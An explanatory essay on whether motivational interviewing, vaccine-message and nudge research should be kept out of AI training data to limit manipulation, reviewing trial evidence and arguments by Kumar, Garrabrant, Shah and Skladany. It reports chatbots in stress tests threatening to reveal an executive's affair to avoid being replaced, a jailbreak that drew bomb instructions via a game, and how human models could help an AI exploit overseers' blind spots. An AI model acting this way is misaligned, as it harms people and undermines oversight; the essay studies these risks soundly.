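# Health Behavior and Health Communication Research as a Source of Persuasion Knowledge for AI Systems

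## Why would anyone withhold health behavior research from an AI system?

Health behavior research is the study of why people do or do not act for their health, and of interventions meant to change what they do. Researchers study, for example, how to help a smoker quit, how to word a flu shot reminder, and how to get someone with high blood pressure to keep taking their pills. Psychologists, physicians, nurses and economists do this work, and they publish much of it in medical journals, alongside papers on proteins and tumors. Much of what they learn is persuasion knowledge, meaning knowledge that helps someone change another person's beliefs, intentions or actions.

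Language models learn from these journals, among much other human writing. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, from which it picks up facts, styles and patterns of reasoning. In post-training, they use examples, ratings or rewards to shape how the model behaves. Recent gains in capability come increasingly from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's International AI Safety Report. To keep a model from learning something, a developer can try data filtering, which means removing the material before training starts.

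Some people who worry about AI systems manipulating humans have asked whether a scientific system needs to know about humans at all. They have in mind a domain-restricted system, which its developers make capable in a single field, such as biomedicine, and keep ignorant of others. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built a small one, a language model that analyzes how beams bend and is useless, by design, at everything else. They wanted reliability and had no particular concern with manipulation, but they distinguished between stronger and weaker forms of restriction. The strongest comes from training a model from scratch on one field's data. A weaker form comes from specializing a model after general pretraining, when it has already been trained on novels, advice columns and sales manuals.

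### The case for AI that does not model humans

The argument for keeping knowledge about people out of an AI system goes back at least to *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A human model here means whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge and react. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about very capable general systems, and they gave two main reasons for caution.

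One reason is to make the system's work easier to check. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and its builders first test it on made-up city data. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments, but the builders have only human judgment to evaluate them with. If the system has no knowledge of human judgment, a design that looks good to the builders most likely looks good because it is good. If the system has learned what people approve of, its designs will be suited partly to the passengers and partly to the builders, who cannot easily tell the difference.

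Suppose 50 of 100 candidate designs are good and 50 are bad, and a reviewer likes all the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. When the reviewer likes a design, the reviewer is right 50 times out of 55, or about 91% of the time. If the system learns what reviewers like and gets 40 of the bad designs to pass, the same reviewer is right 50 times out of 90, or about 56% of the time. The reviewer is no worse at the job, but the audit is no longer independent of what is being audited. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

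Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system's ignorance of humans would not remove the problem entirely. Builders who keep rejecting flawed designs and debugging the system until they like the results also unintentionally select for flaws they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not throughout its search for an answer.

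Their other reason is the risk of manipulation. A good psychological model of people would help a system work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, which loopholes they overlook and how they would react if it behaved differently. A small error in the system's goals or code is then enough for it to start using that knowledge against them. The same error would probably do less harm in a system that lacked the knowledge.

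Human models are less hypothetical now than in 2019. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) presents models that predict people's choices in psychology experiments. The researchers acknowledge that someone could misuse such models, though they think the abstract laboratory tasks in the training data limit the risk. *HumanLLM* (2026) comes closer to the original worry, since the model it describes simulates authority bias, reciprocity and conformity, and its developers advise against using it in political messaging or automated negotiation. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), researchers found that AI agents could sway people's financial and emotional decisions, and they warned that a hidden incentive might be enough to make an agent manipulative, even if nobody had explicitly designed it to manipulate. This finding about people's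 susceptibility leaves open where the agents got the ability.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their own case decisive, and they listed many difficulties. It is hard to tell a system what you want if it has no model of you. A transit network is for people, so even the task description contains information about them, and abstract puzzles contain traces of whoever set them. A restricted system may also be less valuable. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger wrote that how much value is lost under "STEM AI", a proposal to confine advanced systems to science and engineering, depends on whether general systems turn out to be feasible and economically necessary. General-purpose systems are now common, so the loss is not small.

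Kumar and Garrabrant thought an AI trained in an artificially generated virtual world was much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A language model trained only on biomedicine is still trained on human text. They also thought the choice was close to all-or-nothing: developers should do human modeling very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. Removing one literature from the training data while keeping other human prose does neither. A defender of filtering would have to argue that partial ignorance makes a model partly safer, which may be true, but Kumar and Garrabrant did not argue for it.

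### What oversight teaches

Garrabrant returned to the subject in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a more skeptical DeepMind researcher, which Bensinger (2021) posted as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then, Garrabrant's main concern was what an overseer could detect by looking inside a system. He thought that with enough work, researchers might learn to tell a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of telling a system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them in order to manipulate them. He therefore thought it would be better to forbid all thinking about people, since an overseer could check whether a system followed that rule.

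Shah first said that the amount of human modeling a system needs depends mostly on its task, with physics needing little and sales and marketing needing a lot. During the conversation, the two of them concluded that the method of supervision matters too. An overseer can give feedback only on whether the answer was right, which in physics has little to do with people. The overseer can also give feedback on how the system reached its answer. This process feedback conveys a good deal about the humans who give it, because nobody has a method for judging reasoning that is free of human habits. Shah guessed that it would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a number he immediately said he had made up, and add perhaps 1% to a sales system.

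Garrabrant considered this leakage a drawback of oversight, while Shah considered it a reason not to insist on ignorance. If human oversight teaches a system about humans, a developer who insists on keeping the system ignorant has to give up much of that oversight, which Shah thought was the better protection. He also expected ignorance not to last as systems grew more capable, since a system far more intelligent than people, with goals of its own, would have reason to learn about them and could do so quickly.

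Shah and Garrabrant disagreed mostly about how well oversight can work. Shah was optimistic, while Garrabrant was not. Garrabrant's fallback argument was that manipulation and badly supervised reasoning are different risks, and that some researchers should work on the first because it had been neglected. Neither thought that AI without human models was likely to succeed, but both thought it would be good to steer AI toward tasks like physics and engineering and away from tasks like marketing.

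Current language models get much of their human feedback in post-training, when people rate answers and the model learns which ones they prefer. A model pretrained without any psychology texts could still learn from its raters what people find convincing. This limits how well any filter on pretraining data can keep a model from learning to persuade.

### A proposal to ban the research

Kumar and Garrabrant named no books or journals to remove. Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, went further in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, calling on lawmakers to prohibit behavioral economics and neuroscience research in AI training data. The essay, dated November 20, 2025, is an opinion piece in Noema, a general magazine, and is not based on an experiment. Skladany's subjects include health law, AI and intellectual property, according to the school's notice of the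 essay.

Skladany calls such prohibitions "datarails", after the guardrails that developers put on a model's outputs. The banned material would include research on framing effects (how the presentation of a choice alters the decision), loss aversion, anchoring, herd behavior, choice overload and present bias (the tendency to favor immediate rewards over later ones). It would also include research on how brain regions interact and how time pressure, rewards and punishments affect decisions.

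The argument for withholding this research is that guardrails are weak. Users keep finding ways around them; Skladany cites a hacker who got bomb-making instructions out of ChatGPT by proposing a game. Manipulation is also harder to catch than a bomb recipe, because it can consist of many small steps that each look harmless. Developers can take their time reviewing a dataset before training, but to guard a model's outputs they have to anticipate every trick.

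Developers may object that they cannot remove this knowledge from existing models. Skladany replies that retraining is expensive but possible. Another objection is that models may infer human weaknesses from the way people write to one another. Skladany grants that this could happen but says it does not excuse doing nothing. To enforce a ban, Skladany suggests that governments could demand documentation, inspect random samples of training data, try to extract the banned knowledge from finished models, and pay bounties to hackers who succeed in extracting it.

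The second of these objections deserves more attention than it gets. Skladany cites Chinese censorship of topics such as Tiananmen Square as a precedent for removing a subject. Censors can find text about a particular event by searching for names, dates and places. Loss aversion is harder to search for because it is a pattern of behavior that appears in advertisements, haggling, divorce and much fiction, usually without being named. Removing the research papers would remove the name and the measurements, but the essay offers no evidence on how much of the pattern would go with them.

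Skladany's opening example does not help the case for withholding much either. In stress tests by the AI company Anthropic, chatbots with access to an executive's email learned that the executive planned to replace them, and often threatened to reveal the executive's affair. This was manipulation, but it relied on a fact about one person that the models had found in an inbox and the idea that people fear exposure, neither of which has to come from a behavioral economics journal.

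Near the end of the essay, Skladany concedes in one sentence that one could make a case for letting limited AI systems use behavioral economics and neuroscience to improve medical and public health research in specific contexts. This exception covers the health behavior research discussed here.

### Why medical journals are the hard case

A developer who wants a biomedical system that knows little about people can't rely on the choice of field alone to keep out research on persuasion. Medical journals publish trials of how to change minds in the same format as drug trials, and often in the same issues, so anyone who collects the journals wholesale gets both. Leitão Filho and colleagues give PubMedBERT, a model trained from scratch on biomedical text, as an example of strong restriction. Its text came from PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature, which lists studies of counseling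 and reminder letters as well as studies of enzymes.

Five literatures matter most. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counseling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change, and researchers have tried it on drinking, smoking, diet and much else. Studies of vaccine messages compare wordings, senders and timings to see which get more people vaccinated. A nudge changes how a clinic or an employer presents a choice, for instance by making one option the default, without removing options or changing incentives much. Adherence research covers how closely patients follow an agreed treatment and what helps them stick with it. Risk communication research covers how people understand and respond to a danger when it is shown as a percentage, a count or a picture.

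Skladany's list of banned concepts overlaps heavily with health behavior and health communication research. Framing is a standard topic in risk communication, vaccine messages commonly mention what other people do, and present bias is one explanation of why people skip pills whose benefit lies years away. The medical exception would therefore restore a fair part of what the ban removes. Skladany would keep this research from general chatbots but let some medical systems have it, while people who want a biomedical system that cannot manipulate anyone want to keep it from the medical system in particular. The two plans are compatible only if medicine gets more than one kind of system, with a separate one for public health.

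### Four parts of persuasion knowledge

Whether withholding this research would achieve anything depends on what a persuader uses. Persuasion knowledge can be divided into four parts: findings about what works, conversational skill, knowledge of the particular person, and facts that serve as arguments. An ordinary consultation can involve all four.

A doctor is seeing a patient who has turned down the flu shot two years running. Before the visit, the clinic sent a reminder using the wording that had brought in the most patients in a trial. That choice draws on a finding about what works. When the patient says, "I never get sick anyway," the doctor doesn't argue but asks what a week in bed would mean at home this winter. Knowing to ask that, and noticing when to drop the subject, is conversational skill. The doctor also knows this particular person, and remembers that the patient looks after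 a newborn grandchild and lost a day's work to a sore arm after an earlier shot. Then the patient asks whether the shot can give you the flu. The doctor explains that it can't, because it contains no live virus, but that it can cause a sore arm or a mild fever for a day or so. Here a fact serves as an argument, and it may well be what persuades this patient.

A filter on training data would remove some of these parts much more easily than others. The fact about live virus is basic virology, which a biomedical system needs. A system would learn about the grandchild and the sore arm from the patient's record or the conversation, not from journals. Conversational skill is partly covered in the counseling literature, which includes manuals and sample dialogues, but it also appears wherever people write down how they talk to each other, and human raters may reward it in post-training. Findings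 about what works are the easiest part to find and remove, because they are in papers with recognizable titles and abstracts, but it is much less clear whether they contribute most to persuasion.

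## What does motivational interviewing teach about changing a person's mind?

Motivational interviewing (MI) comes closer to teaching conversational skill than most health behavior research does. The American psychologist William Miller introduced it in 1983 to help people with drinking problems, according to *A qualitative interview study of patient experiences of receiving motivational enhancement therapy*, a study of Swedish addiction care. In *Behavior change*, de Moraes, Borges and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,300 randomized trials and around 150 reviews since then.

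Motivational interviewing (MI) assumes that people with an unhealthy habit are usually ambivalent rather than unmotivated. A smoker, for example, has reasons to quit and reasons to continue. De Moraes and colleagues explain that ambivalent people tend to hear well-meant advice as an attack on their freedom to choose, and often don't follow it. An MI counselor therefore tries to get the smoker to make the case for quitting.

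### How a session works

A counselor has four tasks. Engaging means building a relationship by listening with interest and without judging. Focusing means agreeing on what to work on, such as smoking rather than diet. Evoking means drawing out the person's own reasons for change, and planning means working with the person to turn those reasons into a concrete next step.

Counselors use four basic skills in all of these tasks. Open questions are ones a person can't answer with yes or no. Affirmations acknowledge a strength or an effort. Reflections restate what the person has just said, either nearly word for word (a simple reflection) or with a guess at what lies behind it (a complex one). Summaries restate several things the person has said so that the counselor can check they understood them.

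Many counselors who have never heard of MI ask open questions and reflect, but MI also teaches counselors to listen for change talk and sustain talk. Change talk is anything a person says in favor of changing, such as "I want to cut back" or "I've done it before." Sustain talk is anything in favor of staying the same. The central hypothesis, as *Mechanisms of Action of Brief Alcohol Interventions Remain Largely Unknown* puts it, is that people are more likely to be persuaded by what they hear themselves say. If so, a counselor who elicits more change talk and less sustain talk should see more change.

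Suppose a bus driver who smokes a pack a day sees a nurse about a cough. The nurse asks if they can spend a few minutes talking about smoking, and the driver shrugs and agrees. This is focusing, and asking permission also helps with engaging.

The nurse asks, "What does smoking do for you?" This open question is meant to invite the case for smoking. The driver responds with sustain talk, saying that a cigarette is the only break in the day. The nurse offers a reflection instead of an argument: "Ten minutes when nobody wants anything from you."

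"Right," says the driver. "Though my daughter's started counting them." The second sentence is change talk, because it gives a reason to quit. The nurse could respond to the breaks or the daughter, and chooses the daughter: "You don't like her worrying about you." This is a complex reflection, since the driver never mentioned worry. The driver agrees and adds, "I stopped for four months when she was born," which is change talk about ability. The nurse replies with an affirmation: "Four months, with a newborn in the house. That took some doing."

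The nurse then summarizes that smoking gives the driver the only quiet in the day, that the daughter is counting, and that the driver has managed four months without smoking. The nurse asks, "Where does that leave you?" The driver says, "I could probably drop the ones at the depot." This commitment is weak, but it is enough to start planning, so the nurse asks which day would be good to begin.

The nurse has given no information about lungs and has not told the driver to quit. But the nurse has chosen which remarks to follow up, asking more about the one on the daughter and not returning to the one on the breaks until the summary.

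### How much it changes behavior

Trials of MI measure different outcomes, such as drinks, cigarettes and steps. To combine their results, reviewers use an effect size called *d*, which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individual results spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

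*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl, Kunz and colleagues, 2010) pooled 119 studies and found an average effect of 0.22, using a version of *d* with a small statistical correction. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who received MI did better than about 59% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. About a quarter of the comparisons showed no benefit or favored the other group, and another quarter showed an effect of 0.50 or more.

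The effect depended largely on what the comparison group received. Against a waiting list, a leaflet or unspecified usual care, it was 0.28. Against a specific treatment, such as cognitive behavioral therapy or a 12-step program, it was 0.09, which could be due to chance. MI seems to do better than very little help and about as well as other structured help. It may also be quicker, since clients spent an average of 207 minutes in MI and 308 in the specific treatments. That difference fell just short of statistical significance.

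*Effectiveness of behavioural interventions with motivational interviewing on physical activity outcomes* (Zhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a BMJ review of 97 randomized trials with 27,811 adults, found a larger effect. Programs that included MI raised total physical activity by 0.45 standard deviations, or about 1,323 steps a day, based on a typical standard deviation of 2,940 steps. Moderate to vigorous activity rose by about 95 minutes a week. The reviewers rated their certainty as low for total activity and very low for moderate to vigorous activity. Results varied widely between trials, and their pattern suggested that some trials with disappointing results had never been published.

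The benefit also faded. For programs lasting four to six months, the effect on total activity was 0.99 when the program ended, 0.23 at follow-ups of 7 to 12 months, and practically zero beyond a year. Only two trials of these programs followed people for more than a year, but the reviewers found no evidence of benefit after the first year across programs of all lengths. *Motivational interviewing* (Hettema, Steele and Miller, 2005) earlier reported a similar decline, from 0.77 soon after treatment to 0.30 at follow-ups of up to a year. Lundahl and colleagues found no significant fading, but few of their comparisons went past a year.

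In most of the physical activity trials, people in the MI group got more attention than people in the comparison group. Seven trials measured total activity after giving both groups a similar amount of support, and they showed no significant difference. The BMJ review suggests that the extra support, rather than MI, may explain the overall benefit. This is plausible but not settled, because the estimate from those seven trials was 0.43, nearly the same as the overall figure, and its margin of error ran from slightly below zero to above 0.9. That range is compatible with MI having a large effect or none.

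Results for children are mixed. Kao, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Motivational Interviewing in Pediatric Obesity*, pooled 31 studies to examine eight behaviors. Children whose families received MI ate fewer calories, fewer snacks and less fat, and were more active, with effect sizes between 0.20 and 0.29. Fruit and vegetable intake, dairy, sugary drinks and screen time did not change significantly. The few studies with longer follow-up covered four of the eight behaviors and found no significant effect on any of them, and all four average effects were slightly unfavorable.

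These results are modest for a method that people sometimes call a powerful way to change minds. They also come mostly from people who had agreed to join a health study, so they are a poor guide to how well the method would work on someone who doesn't want to change.

### Is it the change talk?

Even where MI works, its theory may not correctly explain why. To test the theory, researchers record sessions and have coders label what the counselor and client say. The researchers then check whether good MI technique goes with more change talk, and whether more change talk goes with better behavior later.

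*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing Process* (Magill, Apodaca and colleagues, 2018) combined 36 studies, most of them about alcohol or other drugs, with 3,025 participants in total. It reports correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. Counselors who used more MI technique heard more change talk (0.55) but also more sustain talk (0.40). This is partly because longer sessions contain more of all three, and partly because a counselor who explores ambivalence will hear both sides of it.

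The second link was weaker. The amount of change talk did not predict whether people later drank less or used fewer drugs, but more sustain talk predicted worse results (0.19), as did a lower share of change talk in the total (0.16). The share of change talk was only slightly higher when a greater share of the counselor's behavior fitted the method (0.11). If the two links formed a simple chain, the correlation between the counselor's technique and the client's later behavior through this route would be 0.11 times 0.16, or about 0.02. This is only a rough estimate, because Magill and colleagues pooled the two links separately and did not test the whole chain within each study.

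Other reviews don't fully agree. Miller's bibliography, *Systematic and Meta-Analyses of Research on Motivational Interviewing* (2026), summarizes several of them. Pace and colleagues (2017) also found that sustain talk predicted worse outcomes and that change talk did not predict outcomes. Romano and Peters (2016) found that client language in favor of change was consistently related to good outcomes. Their finding may differ because they relied on what studies had reported, and researchers are more likely to report a link when they find one. Magill and colleagues asked researchers for their raw correlations and got them for 34 of 36 samples.

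A more recent test also went against the theory. Llanes, Amastae and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Motivational-Type Interviews on Participants’ Language*, interviewed 150 students who had mixed feelings about their use or non-use of cannabis. The strength of a student's commitment language did not predict cannabis use two months later. One of the researchers was Paul Amrhein, whose 2003 study of drug users had suggested that commitment language was the key to MI. The new study is limited evidence against the theory, because about a third of the students had never used cannabis and the interviewers left out the part of MI that steers people toward change.

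Sustain talk predicts what clients do later better than change talk does, but it may not cause it. A person who defends drinking at length may be someone who was going to keep drinking whatever the counselor said. There is somewhat better evidence that counselors influence what clients say in the session. *Mechanisms of motivational interviewing in health promotion* cites studies of the order of remarks, in which counselors' techniques prompted clients' responses more strongly than the reverse. We can therefore learn more from MI research about steering a conversation than about changing what people do afterwards.

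### What could a reader of the journals reproduce?

A reader can learn from a typical trial report what effect a program called MI had, but little about what anybody said or how to conduct the conversation. The report gives the number and length of the sessions, who led them, perhaps how the counselors were trained, and what happened to the participants. In the trials that Zhu, Sinha and colleagues reviewed, people were offered anywhere from one to 70 sessions, and the typical session lasted 33 minutes. The reviewers had planned to check whether their results held up without the trials in which counselors had strayed from the method, but they couldn't because the trials reported fidelity, meaning how closely counselors followed MI, so poorly. Miller also warns in his bibliography that many trials document little or nothing about fidelity.

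Some journal articles give more detail. *Integration of an Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment Program*, the plan for a trial on drug use and HIV risk, quotes the kinds of client statements a counselor should reinforce or discourage. It also notes that advising, confronting, directing and warning are associated with more sustain talk. *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence* uses 66 recorded sessions with people with schizophrenia to estimate how likely each kind of patient statement was after each kind of therapist statement. After a question about not taking medication, 58% of patients' replies were sustain talk and 8% were change talk. After a question that covered both sides, 19% were sustain talk and 36% were change talk. Affirmations, which the researchers expected to bring out change talk, mostly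 got a neutral reply.

Treatment manuals and session transcripts contain details of counseling that trial reports leave out. A manual may suggest wording, an order of steps and ways to respond when a client resists. A transcript shows how a counselor handles remarks that manuals don't cover, including the counselor's hesitations and mistakes. Much of this material is in books, training courses and research archives rather than medical journals, so a system trained only on journals would have relatively little of it in its training data.

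Fidelity coding schemes may be the most useful of these texts to a persuader, because they turn a conversation into a score. In the best-known schemes, coders calculate measures such as the ratio of reflections to questions and the share of reflections that are complex. The scheme that Llanes and colleagues used also rates the client's statements from −5 to +5. "I will probably quit" gets +2, while "There is no doubt about it; I will quit" gets +5. With a scale like this, someone could try different replies and keep the ones that raise the score. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, built something similar to test counseling chatbots. Their simulated smokers become willing to discuss next steps once a running count of change talk minus sustain talk reaches 3. A developer could train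 a system to raise such a score, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean a changed habit, because client language only weakly predicts behavior.

Human counselors don't learn MI well from reading alone. One review in Miller's bibliography, by Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), found that training in MI and cognitive behavioral therapy changed practitioners' behavior more than reading a treatment manual did, and that adding supervision helped further. Even training often falls short. Hall and colleagues (2016) found only two training studies in which at least 75% of clinicians reached a beginner's standard in the spirit of MI. Another review, by Schwalbe and colleagues (2014), found that skills wore off within six months unless trainees got feedback or coaching. *Automated Behavioral Coding to Enhance the Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing* reports that counselors at a Dutch suicide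 prevention helpline used MI techniques consistently in chats but could not use them strategically enough to elicit the change talk they needed.

Following a manual closely may not help either. In the trials that compared MI with a specific treatment, Lundahl and colleagues found an effect of 0.45 when counselors worked without a manual and 0.00 when they used one. A manual might make counselors less responsive. But the more rigorous of these trials also tended to find smaller effects, and careful researchers may be more likely to use manuals. In trials where the comparison group got little or no help, using a manual made no significant difference.

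It is uncertain how far these limits apply to a language model. A counselor who has read a transcript still has to find the right words under pressure, while a model learns to produce text by training on text. Transcripts and worked dialogues would probably teach it more than trial reports. If a developer removed every MI trial from the training data but kept the transcripts, most of the instruction in how to do MI would remain, even without the evidence that it works.

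### Whose aims does it serve?

MI is gentle but not neutral. Miller and colleagues themselves called it "client-centered, directive" in their 2005 review. Llanes and colleagues say that standard interviews "subtly guide" people toward a particular outcome. They removed that part from their own interviews because recreational cannabis was becoming legal and they did not want to favor either choice. Their decision shows that steering is a choice, since a counselor can listen, reflect and explore ambivalence without it.

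A critic can therefore describe MI as influence that is hard to notice. The counselor has a goal in mind and decides which remarks to pursue, while the client leaves believing they thought it all through alone. The bus driver might have resisted a lecture, but would find it harder to resist an argument that seemed to be their own.

Miller and Stephen Rollnick, who developed the method together, answer this in their definition of it. In their current definition, quoted in *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing*, the purpose is to strengthen people's "own motivation and commitment". On this view the counselor adds no new motive. The driver did stop for four months, has a daughter who counts cigarettes, and would rather she didn't have to. The counselor helps the driver act on what the driver already cares about, and the driver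 can still say no.

This is a good answer when someone wants help with a habit they dislike, but a weaker one when someone else has chosen the goal. Magill and colleagues included programs for students whose universities had ordered them to attend after breaking alcohol rules, and Miller's bibliography has a section on offenders. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* points out that change talk can also come from pressure rather than a person's own wishes. A smoker who says "I need to stop" out of guilt gets a high score from a coder, but may not be willing to stop.

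The founders' defense also depends on the counselor's intentions, which are not part of the technique. Most people have some reason to want a new car, and a salesperson could draw it out with the same open questions and reflections. The technique relies on existing ambivalence, so it should be least effective on a person who has no doubts, but people are ambivalent about many things besides smoking.

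## What have vaccine messages and nudges been shown to do?

Vaccine messages are much easier to study than motivational interviews, which take about half an hour and go differently with every patient. A vaccine message is a text or letter of a few lines, and everyone who gets it reads nearly the same words. Researchers can send one wording to 100,000 people and another to 100,000 others, then check pharmacy or clinic records to see who got the shot. These trials are among the largest in medicine, and they give a good measure of how much wording changes what people do.

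Several of these trials are megastudies, large trials that test many interventions at once against one shared control group. Researchers usually report the results in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 42% is 2 points, though press releases may use the relative increase, which is 5%.

### How the messages are meant to work

Most vaccination nudges suit people who are willing to get a vaccine but haven't yet, such as a woman of 60 who gets a flu shot most years but hasn't had one by December. She may have forgotten, and a reminder brings the shot back to mind. Or she may have meant to go for weeks without picking a day. A planning prompt asks her to choose a date and time, or suggests one, on the theory that people put off a vague intention more easily than a definite plan.

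With a default appointment, the clinic books a vaccination slot for the patient, who has to cancel it if she doesn't want it. Milkman, Ellis and colleagues write in *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* that small amounts of effort have an outsized effect on behavior, so people often end up with whatever happens when they do nothing. They cite a 2010 study in which default appointments raised vaccination by 11.7 percentage points.

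Another device is to tell a patient that a shot is "reserved" or "waiting" for her. Researchers have suggested several reasons this might help. People value things more once they feel they own them, which psychologists call the endowment effect. The phrase may also imply that the pharmacy recommends the shot, or that getting it will be quick. Buttenheim, Milkman and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Ownership Text Message Wording and Reminders*, add that a patient may feel she owes something in return if a clinic has set a dose aside for her. Because the phrase could have all these effects at once, a trial of it can't show which explanation is right.

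Social norm messages tell people what others are doing, for instance that more Americans than ever are getting the flu shot. People may take this as evidence that the shot is sensible, or they may not want to differ from everyone else. Health systems can also use social norms with clinicians, by showing them how their patients' vaccination rate compares with their colleagues'.

Clinician endorsement relies on trust. A doctor who recommends the vaccine can also answer objections, which a text message usually can't. Endorsement is the only one of these techniques that routinely gives people a new reason to get vaccinated.

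### Three American megastudies

In the fall of 2020, a megastudy of 47,306 patients with upcoming routine appointments at two health systems, Penn Medicine and Geisinger, tested 19 sets of text messages encouraging flu shots. Twenty-six behavioral scientists wrote the messages, which went out in the three days before the visit. Among patients who got no vaccine texts, 42% got a flu shot at the visit or just before it. The texts raised this by 2.1 percentage points on average. Six of the 19 sets did significantly better than no vaccine texts, but the differences among the 19 were small enough to be due to chance.

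The best set raised vaccination by 4.6 percentage points. It had two plain texts, and the second said that a flu vaccine had been reserved for the patient's appointment. Luck probably contributed to the top result out of 19, so the researchers also calculated a more cautious estimate of 2.8 points. Messages tended to do better when they described the shot as reserved and when they sounded like something a doctor's office would send. A picture joke about the flu was among the least effective.

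Buttenheim and colleagues tested the "reserved" wording directly in a smaller trial nested in this megastudy. Among patients who read on the evening before a visit that a flu shot had been reserved for them, 34.6% got the shot, compared with 33.2% of those who read that flu shots would be available and 31.3% of those who got neither message. The 1.4-point difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. With about 3,400 people per group, the trial could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 3 points, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit. Buttenheim and colleagues concluded that the wording might be worth using because changing it costs almost nothing, but they warned that such variations may add little.

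The second megastudy took place the same fall at Walmart pharmacies, with 689,693 patients. According to *A guide to megastudies*, the organizers asked roughly 100 behavioral scientists for proposals, received more than 30 and chose nine, which together produced 22 messages. The messages varied in length, and one included a joke, another a request to text back a promise to get the shot. The Communication Initiative's summary, *A 680,000-person Megastudy of Nudges to Encourage Vaccination in Pharmacies*, reports that 29.4% of people who got no message had a flu shot at Walmart by the end of the year. All 22 messages raised that rate, by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The most effective was again a pair of plain texts, the second of which said that a flu shot was "waiting for you at Walmart". It added 2.9 points, or 2.7 after a correction for the possibility that luck helped it rank first.

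The third and largest, by Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, included more than 3.66 million customers of the pharmacy chain CVS in November 2022. All had completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccination, and the messages were meant to get them to take an updated booster. Every message said the booster was recommended and waiting, and most added something to this baseline, such as local infection rates, a suggested appointment time or a signature from the customer's own pharmacy. One offered a free Lyft ride to the pharmacy and back.

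Among customers who got no reminder, 5.09% got the booster at CVS within 30 days. The eight text reminders raised this by an average of 1.05 percentage points. The gain was still 0.90 points after 90 days, so the texts did more than speed up boosters people would have gotten anyway. They also raised flu vaccination by 0.34 points, although none mentioned flu.

Offering a free ride did not increase vaccination beyond the baseline reminder. The White House had backed a similar offer in 2021 without evaluating it. Milkman and colleagues infer that forgetfulness is a bigger obstacle than transportation for people who have been vaccinated before.

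### What is the best wording worth?

The CVS results allow a rough estimate of how much it helps to know which message works best. Among a million customers like those in the trial, about 50,900 would get the booster at CVS within 30 days without a reminder. An average reminder would add about 10,500 boosters, or one for every 95 people who receive it. The best and worst messages differed by 0.26 percentage points, or about 2,600 boosters per million people. Choosing the best message instead of picking one at random would add only about 1,500 boosters on average.

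Most of the benefit therefore comes from sending any competent reminder. After correcting for luck, Milkman and colleagues estimate that the worst message was about 80% as effective as the best. This probably understates how much wording can matter, since specialists wrote all eight messages using phrases that had done well before. A rude or confusing text might do far worse. Small differences also add up when a message reaches enough people. Across 200 million recipients, 0.26 percentage points would be about half a million boosters.

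At Walmart, neither experts nor lay people predicted that the "waiting for you" message would come first. For the CVS study, 199 lay people and 163 behavioral scientists with PhDs read the messages and the control group's vaccination rate, then forecast the rate for each message. Both groups expected the free ride to win. The typical forecast for it was 25.4% among lay people and 11.9% among experts, but the actual rate was about 6%.

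The forecasters also misjudged which messages would work better than others. Their forecasts had a correlation with the results of −0.01 for lay people, no better than guessing, and 0.24 for experts. The test was partly unfair, because ranking eight messages with nearly equal effects is close to predicting noise. Experts also seem to have overestimated the effects because they were thinking of earlier studies with much higher baseline vaccination rates. The error about the free ride is harder to excuse, because it was the one message both groups were confident would stand out.

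Specialists' failure to predict which message would work best suggests that the trial results contain information that general knowledge of people doesn't supply, and an AI system would lose that information if the trials were withheld from it. At CVS, though, knowing the best message would have made a difference of about a quarter of a percentage point at most. Researchers have since given language models the same forecasting task.

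### Does a winning message travel?

Denmark can send official electronic letters to most of its adults, which makes it a good place to test vaccine messages. In 2022, researchers in the NUDGE-FLU trial randomly assigned 964,870 people aged 65 or over to usual care or one of nine letters about the flu shot. Only two approaches did significantly better than usual care, under which 80.12% got the shot, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Risk of heart problems makes Danes get flu vaccination* (2023). A letter on the possible benefits for the heart raised the rate to 81.00%, and a letter sent twice raised it to 80.85%. The journal article, *Electronic nudges to increase influenza vaccination uptake in Denmark*, gives a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points for the heart letter's effect. The vaccine maker Sanofi paid for the trial.

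The gains were smaller the following year. Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues (2024) tested six letters on 881,373 older Danes in *Electronic nudges for sustained influenza vaccination uptake in older adults*. Together, the letters raised the vaccination rate from 76.02% to 76.32%, but no single letter made a significant difference.

Yet the same team found a large effect in younger people. *Electronic Nudges to Increase Influenza Vaccination in Patients With Chronic Diseases* (Johansen, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2024) studied 299,881 Danes aged 18 to 64 whose illnesses entitled them to a free flu shot. Of those who got a letter, 39.6% had the shot, compared with 27.9% of those who got none. All six letters raised vaccination, and sending a letter twice raised it most, to 41.8%.

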